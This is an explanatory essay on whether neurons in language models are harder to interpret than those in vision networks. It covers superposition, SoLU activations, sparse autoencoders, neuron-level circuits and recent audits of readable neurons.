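Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability changes with model size in the same way for images and text. Around 2017, Olah drew a rough curve for a talk. On this curve, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones are confusing, and still stronger ones become clearer as they learn concepts closer to ours. The LessWrong post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* quotes Nanda doubting that this holds for language. In his experience, one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. He called this "completely unlike images", where tiny models are very hard to interpret.

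Olah replied that people shouldn't take the curve too seriously, but he described the observations behind it, which he called qualitative and unsystematic. He said that a network with no hidden layer that classifies MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is easy to understand. Adding one hidden layer makes the network very hard to understand. Larger convolutional networks for digits or tiny photographs are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

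One possible reason he gave is that a weak model may be unable to represent the right concept and may rely on a mixture of poor shortcuts instead. Another is that small datasets may encourage a network to memorise odd details of particular images. He said the pattern might be peculiar to vision, or even to the models he studied. A different commenter suggested that words suit clean logical rules better than pixels do, because an image network needs many of its parameters just to turn pixels into something meaningful.

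The ratings from *Softmax Linear Units* don't support the idea that neurons in small transformers are easier to read at a glance. About a third of ordinary neurons passed at every size from 1 layer to 64. In a one-layer model, though, only the final calculation of the logits follows the MLP block, so a researcher can work out a neuron's whole effect from its output weights. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in a one-layer SoLU model that fires on base64, a way of writing data as a long string of letters and digits. Its weights make random-looking mixtures of capitals and small letters more likely and ordinary English words less likely, which confirms the reading. Nanda may therefore be right that tiny transformers are easier to understand as a whole, even if the typical neuron is no clearer.

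No one has properly tested Olah's sequence either. His observations end at InceptionV1, which was the smallest network in the human study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. Their finding that larger networks are no easier to interpret therefore applies only to networks beyond InceptionV1. The survey of 835 networks is compatible with both his observations and their finding, since readability could rise up to InceptionV1 and then fall slowly as networks become more accurate.

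Larger models may also divide a concept among more neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw what looked like a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model become several neurons in a larger one, each for a particular character. In an example from Feucht and Bau, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, Python constants and shouting on the internet. Each of the larger model's neurons has a single, exact meaning, but a rater with two minutes may notice only the capitals. A lower score for a large model could then reflect narrower neurons instead of less coherent ones.

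### A matched experiment

A fair comparison would begin with two networks of the same shape. GPT-2 Small and ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, both have 12 layers with 3,072 neurons in each MLP block and use GELU. The third network should be InceptionV1, because much of vision neurons' reputation for being interpretable rests on it. The experimenters would draw eight neurons at random from each layer of the transformers, for 96 per network, and take 96 from across the layers of InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel calculated when planning their study that about 86 units per model would be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

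All participants would see nine strong examples and nine weak ones, then decide which of two new examples activates the neuron more. Each example would be a photograph with one patch outlined or a 32-token passage with its last token marked. The language model should read only those 32 tokens, so that text participants can't see doesn't affect the activation. This excludes neurons that need a longer context, and a smaller second run with 128 tokens would show how much that matters. The weak examples should be chosen at random from the lower half of the neuron's range, because the very lowest activations of a GELU neuron are nearly all the same and participants would learn little from them.

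Each participant would answer four questions per neuron. The strong test example would come from the top of the range in one question and from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles in the other three. The experimenters must rank single patches and single tokens to compute these percentiles, because the earlier image study ranked whole photographs by the unit's average activation over the picture, which has no obvious equivalent in text. They should also record each test example's activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum, since a neuron that fires rarely may not fire at all at the 95th percentile.

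A fifth question would use a weak test example that closely resembles the strong one, so participants could no longer succeed just by matching words or colours. For text, the weak example would end in the same word as the strong one. For images, it would be the most similar-looking patch that barely activates the neuron.

After these questions, participants would say whether the neuron has one meaning, several or none, and describe what they found. Something close to the 80% rule could then be applied to both networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) similarly distinguishes polysemanticity from clarity, which is how easily people can see a common theme in the examples.

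Half of the participants should have two minutes per neuron, and the other half should have as long as they like, with their times recorded. The same people should judge both images and text, so that a strict rater lowers the scores for both.

Some answers will be right without any help from the reference examples, for instance because one photograph is simply more striking. A separate group should therefore answer the questions without seeing them. Barez and colleagues call the difference explanation utility:

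`utility = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)`

They also recommend measuring how far people agree beyond chance, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Two raters who each pass 35% of neurons at random will agree on 54.5% of them, because they will both pass about 12% and both reject about 42%. If the raters' observed agreement is 70%, kappa is only (0.70 − 0.545) / 0.455, or about 0.34. Testing versions of the three networks with random weights would show how much of each score comes from the images and texts themselves.

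With 30 people per neuron and an average of three minutes each, the main comparison would take 432 hours. At the $15 an hour that the earlier image study aimed to pay, this comes to about $6,500 before fees and controls. The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 scores well below ViT-B even without a time limit | Text, or learning to predict it, makes neurons harder to read |
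| GPT-2 scores lower only with the two-minute limit | Text takes longer to read |
| Both transformers score well below InceptionV1 | InceptionV1's architecture is unusually favourable |
| Accuracy is similar, but more GPT-2 neurons have several meanings | Language neurons are as predictable but more polysemantic |

The first result could still be due to either text or the training task, because ViT-B usually learns to classify images while GPT-2 learns to predict the next token. Adding a vision transformer trained to fill in missing patches would help separate the two effects.

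## Why language neurons might be harder

To explain a gap between vision and language neurons, a cause must make neurons harder to interpret, and do so more in language models than in image networks. Superposition, the leading candidate, clearly could make neurons harder to interpret, but the evidence that language models have more of it is weaker. Other possible causes include tokens, gated activation functions, long contexts and how quickly people take in pictures.

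### Why rare features can share neurons

Suppose a network has only one number to store two features, French text and Python code, each present with probability p. It could store French and ignore Python, which would make it wrong whenever Python is present. Or it could store French as +1 and Python as −1, and be wrong only when both are present and cancel out. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) compares the expected errors of these two schemes, which are p and 2p². Storing both is better whenever p is below a half. Its error is 50 times smaller at p = 0.01 and 500 times smaller at p = 0.001.

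Larger layers work in much the same way. Suppose a layer of m neurons stores n features, each along its own random direction. Two random directions are nearly at right angles, with an average squared overlap of 1/m. When a later layer reads one feature, every other active feature adds a small error, which may be positive or negative. About np features are active at once, so if each has a strength of 1, the combined interference has a standard deviation of about

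`√(np / m)`

With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, or eight features per neuron, this gives:

| Chance that a feature is active (p) | Features active at once | Standard deviation of interference | Chance that an absent feature reads above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 410 | 0.89 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 41 | 0.28 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.09 | Under 0.001% |

If a feature is present 1% of the time (p = 0.01), about four in five readings above 0.5 would be false alarms. At p = 0.001, nearly all such readings would be correct.

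Carefully chosen directions would not overlap much less than random ones. A lower bound from Shi and colleagues implies that the best arrangement of 4,096 directions would reduce the average squared overlap by only an eighth. A network can gain more by using facts about the data, for instance by giving opposite directions to features that never occur together. Which features share directions also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a frequent feature interferes with others on more examples, so the same overlap does more harm. Common features should therefore tend to get their own directions, and rare ones should share.

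The number of features active at once matters much more than the total number. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features a layer can store and recover can grow exponentially with the layer's size. Shi and colleagues report that when a later layer reads every feature with a single linear map, the width needed grows nearly with the square of the number active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total.

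### What the toy models learned

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training actually finds such arrangements. They generated artificial inputs x made of features that were usually zero, and trained a small network to squeeze them into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them:

`h = Wx`, and then `x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)`

Training penalized errors on more important features more heavily. With five features and two hidden numbers, a network trained on features that were always present stored only the two most important. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and eventually as all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stored only the two most important, however rare the features were.

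The pentagon shows why the ReLU matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31, while the other pairs have an overlap of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours each read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets all four to zero and lowers feature 1 from 1 to 0.69, so the network outputs the right feature at reduced strength. If features 1 and 3 are active together, however, each reads only 0.19 before the bias and is set to zero, while feature 2, which is inactive, reads 0.62 and stays positive. The network then outputs only the wrong feature, which is tolerable if features 1 and 3 rarely occur together.

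The toy models had known features and were trained only to reconstruct their inputs. They show that superposition helps when features are rare, and that ordinary training can produce it. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Are language features rarer than visual ones?

Olah linked superposition to language models in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, but gave no data. Olah thought superposition was the driving force in language models, and that their features seemed typically much sparser than those of vision models, meaning that each feature is present less often.

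The idea is plausible because a language model has to represent thousands of towns, chemicals and minor politicians, and almost all tokens have nothing to do with any of them. Curves, edges and patches of fur, by contrast, turn up in a large share of photographs. But image networks also have rare features, such as violins, so whether language features are rarer overall has to be measured.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues provide one in *Prisma* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP-B/32, a vision transformer that learned from captioned images, and found about 500 or more active features on each image patch. Published autoencoders for GPT-2 Small have 12 to 74 active features per token and explain the activations about equally well. The CLIP dictionary held 49,152 features, so the average feature was active on about 1% of patches. In a dictionary of the same size, the average GPT-2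 feature would be active on 0.02% to 0.15% of tokens. In the table above, that is roughly the difference between frequent false alarms and almost none.

Joseph and colleagues offer four explanations. Images may contain more information at each position, without the power law of language, in which a few words are very common and a huge number are rare. The special token that summarises the whole image may behave differently from the ordinary patches. Researchers developed the training methods on language models, and methods designed for images might find sparser features. Finally, CLIP-B/32 divides an image into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens. Adjusting for this roughly 20-fold difference reduces 500 to 25, which is within the range for language.

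The adjustment helps to explain the gap, but the gap still matters for superposition. Features interfere when they are active in the same vector, so a patch with 500 active features has a lot of potential interference however few patches there are. The adjustment suggests that the cause may be the size of the patches rather than images in general. A vision transformer with much smaller patches might have fewer active features in each one.

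This is still the best quantitative support for Olah's claim, but it is indirect. An autoencoder's features are estimates, and how many are active depends partly on how strongly its training penalises activity. The GPT-2 figures also describe the residual stream, not the MLP neurons, and CLIP-B/32 is a different kind of network from InceptionV1.

In image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues used their human ratings to check whether units that activate more sparsely are easier to understand, as one might expect of a unit that responds to one very particular thing. They found no meaningful relation. This rules out a simple rule that rarely active neurons are harder to read, but it does not test Olah's comparison between vision and language, because a unit's sparseness is different from the sparseness of the features it carries. A unit that responds to five very rare things can be active as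 often as one that responds to a single, less rare thing. Rare features might also have opposing effects, making some units more specific and others more mixed.

If the data matters more than the architecture, transformers trained on other kinds of data should differ too. Shi and colleagues describe a time-series forecasting transformer for which a larger dictionary of features brought little benefit. Large parts of the dictionary stayed inactive, and widening it changed forecast accuracy by only about 0.2% on average. The study's conclusion was that this model did not need superposition to perform well. The result covers only one layer of one model, but it suggests that being a transformer is not enough to produce the problem.

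### Mixed neurons in real language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases could, in a small group, identify one phrase, such as "social security". The researchers also compared the models' weights with those of toy models, in which large input weights and negative biases filter out interference. They concluded that the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

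There is good reason to expect early language layers to represent more features than they have neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even a tiny fraction of them would outnumber the neurons in a layer. The early layers of an image network have far fewer things to detect. InceptionV1, for example, can cover curves at a range of angles with a few dozen neurons. This may be the clearest structural difference between the two kinds of network, and it is consistent with the difficulty Olah and others had in interpreting the first MLP layer of language models.

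This finding is harder to reconcile with the explanation scores, which were highest in GPT-2 XL's early layers. The two findings are compatible if neurons shared by many features respond to short, fixed phrases. A description that lists the phrases can predict such a neuron's activations fairly well, even though the phrases have nothing in common. So a neuron in superposition could be predictable without having a single meaning. Rare phrases would also be missing from most test excerpts, so an incomplete list would score better than it should.

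Mixed neurons can form even in networks with at least as many neurons as features, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues that Shi and colleagues describe. A network's weights are random before training, so two features may happen to excite the same neuron most. Some kinds of noise and some penalties used in training can then preserve this overlap. Such overlaps could be common. If 512 features each landed on one of 512 neurons at random, about 37% of the neurons would get no feature, 37% would get one and 26% would get two or more.

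These accidents could happen as easily in an image network as in a language model. If they cause most polysemantic neurons, the fact that language has rarer features would matter less. Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, so the claim that superposition is the main cause of unreadable language neurons is reasonable but still a guess.

### SoLU as an experiment

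The activation function SoLU, or softmax linear unit, comes close to an experiment on superposition, because Elhage and colleagues designed it to make sharing difficult. It takes the whole vector x of inputs to a layer's neurons and calculates

`SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)`

entry by entry. Softmax turns the inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger inputs getting much larger weights. Each neuron's activation therefore depends on the others in its layer, as it does not with ReLU or GELU.

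| Inputs to four neurons | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the large inputs almost eliminate the small ones. In the second, a feature that excites a single neuron passes through nearly unchanged. In the third, a feature that excites four neurons weakly loses three quarters of its strength. Training should therefore favour features that each have a dedicated neuron.

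The new function made neurons more readable but worsened performance. With SoLU alone, a model typically performed only as well as an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts this, because a network should have to drop some features if they can't share neurons.

The researchers then added layer normalisation (LayerNorm) right after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activations and rescales the result to a standard size. With this change, the SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and their neurons were still more readable. Any difference in performance was equivalent to making the model at most 5% larger or smaller.

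LayerNorm also undoes much of SoLU's suppression of features spread over several neurons. Suppose the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1) represent a feature spread over four neurons. SoLU shrinks them to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), a vector about six times shorter than the one it produces from (4, 0, 0, 0). But LayerNorm rescales both vectors to the same length, and turns the first back into exactly (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature shared between neurons can therefore still reach later layers at full strength, as long as no single neuron is strongly active at the same time.

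To see whether this happened in practice, one of the researchers studied a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He took around a thousand examples from a range of activation levels, before and after the LayerNorm, and sorted them by whether they fitted this description. After the LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to left and right. Presumably, LayerNorm magnified small traces of other features when nothing else in the layer was strongly active. The check was informal, and he knew which group each example came from, but he thought the effect was too striking to be an accident.

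Performance fell when Elhage and colleagues made it hard for features to share neurons, and recovered when they added LayerNorm, which made sharing possible again. They called this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over rival hypotheses. Another possible explanation for the recovery is that LayerNorm makes training easier. They originally added it for that reason, but came to think that easier training was only part of the explanation.

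The experiment is weak evidence on whether superposition is worse in language, because it had no image network for comparison. A fairly easy test of Olah's claim would be to train an image classifier with SoLU and no LayerNorm. If visual features are less sparse and the network relies less on superposition, the loss in performance should be smaller than 30 to 50%. This test would not depend on autoencoders or on anyone's judgement of what a neuron means.

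### Neurons that join and split words

Some language neurons may look meaningless because they deal with tokens, which are an artificial way to divide text. In the early layers of their larger SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons that assemble words from pieces, such as one that fires on the token "ing" when it completes "Trending". Other neurons separate different uses of the same token. Many of these represent "this token in this language", such as "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, while others distinguish the character "<" in Python, chat logs and web pages.

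In the last layers, other neurons do the reverse and turn words back into tokens. By then the model may in effect have selected the word "stragglers", but it can produce only one token at a time, so it must output "st", "rag" and "glers" in turn. One neuron fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely next. In the middle layers, neurons often represent more abstract ideas, such as clauses that describe music.

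A reader who expects every neuron to stand for a topic will probably give up on the "st" neuron, because the viewer highlights the same two meaningless letters in every passage. Knowing that late neurons spell out words would lead the reader to check the next token and find the answer in seconds. Vision researchers have also benefited from knowing what to expect in each layer. For example, they don't look for dog detectors in the first layers of InceptionV1. They had years to build up this knowledge, so some of the gap reported in 2022 may have come from researchers having less experience with language models.

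Experience cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same researchers who had struggled with early neurons in ordinary models easily understood many in SoLU models. They looked at top examples from the same kind of text in both cases, so the neurons themselves must have differed.

Language models may also have to do more preliminary work because their input comes as tokens. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and compared the vectors for image patches and text tokens as they pass through the layers. Image vectors were organised by meaning from the start. Text vectors acquired meaning gradually, and at an intermediate stage a word's nearest neighbours were still mainly variations on its spelling and form, not synonyms. The comparison is uneven because a separate vision network had already processed the images before they reached the language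 model. A network that starts from raw pixels also has a lot of preliminary work to do, but its early steps produce edges and curves, which people can recognise, while the early steps in language produce fragments such as "ing".

### Gates, long contexts and the reader

Gated activation functions make a neuron harder to interpret, but the difficulty didn't start with them, because GPT-2 has no gates and its neurons still got low explanation scores. Quick ratings also don't show a clear decline in interpretability since then. Chance or a stricter rater could explain the small difference between Elhage and colleagues' ungated neurons and Ye and colleagues' gated ones.

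A more general difficulty is that activations can depend on distant text. The models in *Softmax Linear Units* could read 8,192 tokens, so the cause of an activation could be many pages earlier. Even nearby evidence can be hard to spot. One middle-layer neuron fires on numbers only when they count people. In "the twelve jurors", it would have to fire on "twelve" before the model has read "jurors", so the model must predict from earlier text that the number will count people. A reader who sees "jurors" right after the coloured token can easily miss that earlier evidence.

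Some neurons that depend on long contexts are still easy to interpret. The neurons for Python code and French text depend on a whole passage, and they are among the clearest in any language model, though *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* does not treat them as definitely monosemantic. Their context is easy to read because every part of it shows the same property. Interpretation is harder when one detail several sentences earlier determines whether the neuron fires.

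People also take in images faster than text, and the study by Zimmermann and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. Each question showed 20 images, and the researchers planned around 11 minutes for a session of about 50 questions, or about 13 seconds per question. They rejected sessions shorter than 135 seconds as careless, so they accepted averages as low as about 2.7 seconds per question. A typical reader gets through about 55 words in 13 seconds, which is less than one of the paragraphs that language raters see.

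Slow reading could make language neurons seem harder to interpret than vision neurons even if the networks themselves do not differ, but the SoLU ratings limit how much of the gap it can explain. The raters had the same time and the same sort of text for SoLU neurons as for ordinary ones, so if slow reading were the main reason that most ordinary neurons failed, it should have affected the SoLU neurons nearly as much.

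Text also has an advantage that people mention less often. A language neuron that responds to a concept usually responds to something with a name, because text is made of words. A vision neuron might respond to a kind of shading or texture that people can recognise but have no word for. Tests that require a written description will therefore penalise some vision neurons unfairly, while tests in which people only match pictures will not.

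### The same concepts in an image network

If language neurons are hard to read because of what they represent, an image network that represents the same things should be hard to read too. CLIP offers a way to check. In 2021, OpenAI examined a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a scaled-up ResNet-50, a convolutional network. In its highest layers, OpenAI found neurons for famous people, geographical regions, facial expressions and religious imagery. One neuron responds to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, to pictures of spiders and to the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and the characters "$$$". OpenAI called these multimodal neurons because they respond to the same concept in different forms.

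Elhage and colleagues later recognised some of the same types of neuron in their language models, including neurons for famous people and for regions. They suggested that CLIP had learned them because it was trained to match images to captions, which made concepts that people write about useful for processing images. So features such as "this region of the world" are not unique to language models.

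OpenAI nevertheless found most of the neurons in this network easy to interpret using only feature visualisation and dataset examples. This is evidence against the idea that language neurons are harder to interpret than vision neurons simply because they represent abstract ideas rather than shapes.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers judged for themselves which neurons were "readily interpretable", without a fixed rule or blind ratings, and they were generous about what counts as one concept. A stricter rater might say that the Spider-Man neuron has two meanings, an animal and a superhero. The neurons' position may also matter. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two networks trained with CLIP's method and found that people understood units in later layers better than those in earlier ones. The pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. OpenAI's examples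 come from the highest layers, so they may be among CLIP's easiest neurons to interpret.

CLIP also has features that no single neuron represents. OpenAI's researchers noticed that it could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They could not find a San Francisco neuron, and the city did not seem to break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the network stored it as a direction across many neurons, or as something more complicated. Superposition would predict a similar division, with individual neurons for broad regions that appear often and directions across shared neurons for cities that appear rarely. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has to represent far more such places.

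## When a single neuron is the right thing to study

If CLIP stores San Francisco as a direction across many neurons, someone could read every neuron's page and still not find it. By 2023, many researchers had decided that most language model features were also spread across neurons, so they turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of units from a layer's activations. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that the field gave up on neurons too early.

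### Taking a layer apart

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued against neurons as the unit of analysis, using a one-layer transformer language model with only 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected superposition and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the features.

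An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer it studies. It takes the vector x of the 512 neuron activations at one token and calculates an activation for each of its own features:

`f_i = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)_i`

It then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its activation:

`x′ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i`

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

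`|x − x′|² + λ Σ f_i`

The first term penalises inaccurate copies of x and the second penalises feature activity, so the loss is lowest when the SAE copies x accurately using only a few features per token. Without the second term, the SAE could copy x perfectly by giving every neuron its own feature, and we would learn nothing from those features.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron, in detail. The researchers chose that number, so it isn't a count of the features in the model. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* compares the number of features to a knob that sets the resolution.

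A human rater then scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. This is the strongest evidence from human ratings for preferring features, but a layer of 512 neurons helping to predict all kinds of text is an extreme case. In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, fewer features may have to share each neuron.

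Bricken and colleagues had also tried to make the neurons themselves readable. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but still got polysemantic neurons. To see why, suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If it fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

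In this example, any two features make an equally good pair. In real text, related features often predict similar next words, so grouping them in one neuron would lower the loss further, and that neuron might look general rather than muddled. Much of the recent disagreement about neurons is over whether large models group related features or arbitrary ones.

### Some features have their own neuron

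*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested more than 100 properties with sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to k neurons, and varied k. If one neuron does about as well as many, the property more or less has its own neuron, but if accuracy keeps rising with k, the property is spread across neurons. The paper found both individual neurons for some properties, such as middle-layer neurons for a passage's language, and early neurons that identify a phrase only as a group. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, though not for every property.

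This method can show whether a single neuron is worth studying for a given property, but a good result doesn't show that the neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that identifies French perfectly in the test texts may also fire on chemical formulas, which the test would miss if the texts contained none.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour of a model. Researchers have usually traced fine-grained circuits through features learned by SAEs or similar methods, because they believed a circuit of neurons would be too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neuron circuits can be as small as circuits of learned features.

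Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like" it should prefer "does" to "do". The measure m is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. In the test, they fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and calculated

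`faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))`

where m(none) is the result with every unit fixed at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the model with everything averaged by 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, the preference should then disappear.

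Arora and colleagues made two changes to earlier work. First, they treated the activations inside the MLP block as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the block's output, which, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything individually. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second change was a better way to choose the neurons. Removing each neuron in turn would take too long, so researchers estimate its effect from gradients. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on "The parent" to its value on "The parents" and averages the gradient along the way. In deep networks the result is noisy, and the ten steps used here each need a separate backward pass through the model. The replacement, RelP, needs only one pass. It calculates

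`score = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × gradient`

with a simplified gradient. Wherever the network does something non-linear, RelP treats part of the calculation as a constant. Swish(z), for example, is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that number at its current value. Where the model multiplies two quantities, as in a gated neuron, RelP halves the gradient so that it doesn't count the same effect twice. The simplification affects only the choice of neurons, because the researchers tested the circuits in the original model.

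With both changes, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect results on both tests. Those 200 are fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons, and no more than the number of SAE features needed for the same result. Neuron circuits chosen without the contrasting sentences also did well, which matters because most real behaviour doesn't come with a contrasting sentence to compare.

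### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues identified 257 neurons that contributed to the answer in the chat version of Llama. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues, and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital, and saying Austin. Earlier work with learned features had found the same six groups in a different model.

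The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen number. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but intervening on the "states" group did not. One neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, could by itself change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

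That is a larger effect than Huang and colleagues found when they patched single neurons in GPT-2 XL. The tests differ, though, because patching had to produce a specific new answer, while here the researchers could scale the activation between zero and twice its normal value.

A sparse circuit, in which few units matter, can still be illegible, meaning that people can't say what those units do. A neuron with five unrelated meanings can belong to a very sparse circuit, as long as only one of its meanings affects the task. The agreement test didn't require anyone to know what any of the 200 neurons responded to. In the Dallas circuit, people could make sense of only 23 neurons, fewer than one in ten, and some of their descriptions fitted only loosely. For example, one neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group responds mainly to words ending in "un".

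The number of connections is also a problem. Starting from the 1,000 neurons most important for verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need a principled way to group them.

### The case that most neurons are readable

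In October 2026, Cammarata reported a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately. It found that about 90% of these ends had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs, while 2 to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, had found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

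Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things came to do so step by step, each time adding something related to what they already detected. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its top examples would look unrelated to anyone who hadn't watched it during training. This explains that neuron well, but anyone patient enough can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so raters who don't know which examples come from the same neuron should check the 90% figure. Cammarata also says that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

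Tigges and colleagues provide firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved and found that most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random, so a description could pass even if it was much too broad. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could at best have repaired.

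Looking at a neuron's outputs can also make it look simpler. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic from its inputs. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it adds "John" in both cases, which its automatic description doesn't mention. They used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

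Even if every neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their prediction loss within 2.9% of normal, the same rise that Tigges and colleagues accepted. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues also left one always-active group of neurons out of their count. Including it raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. The verb circuit needed only 200 neurons because it explains a single choice between two words.

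### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar prediction loss. One task was to close a Python string with the matching quotation mark. In its circuit, one neuron detects any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the string.

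These circuits are sparse, and people could follow each step, but making the weights sparser makes a model of a given size less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but OpenAI had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far below the size of the models people use.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, found a design that may avoid this cost. It replaces the MLP block with a large pool of neurons that have no activation function. In each of several parallel channels, a gating network chooses eight neurons and gives each a weight g, and the channel adds up

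`g (w_in · x) w_out`

for the chosen eight. Once the gating network has made its choice, everything that follows is simple multiplication and addition. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design performed as well as or better than the usual ones for the same amount of computing. Adding an activation function made it worse. In a test with 1.2-billion-parameter models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

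The interpretability results come from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. For each token, Schug compared the chosen neurons and their weights with those for tokens in other stories. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for "Max" included other names. The closest matches for "wore" were fairly distant and had no obvious connection. People could interpret combinations of neurons here, but the results don't show that individual neurons are interpretable.

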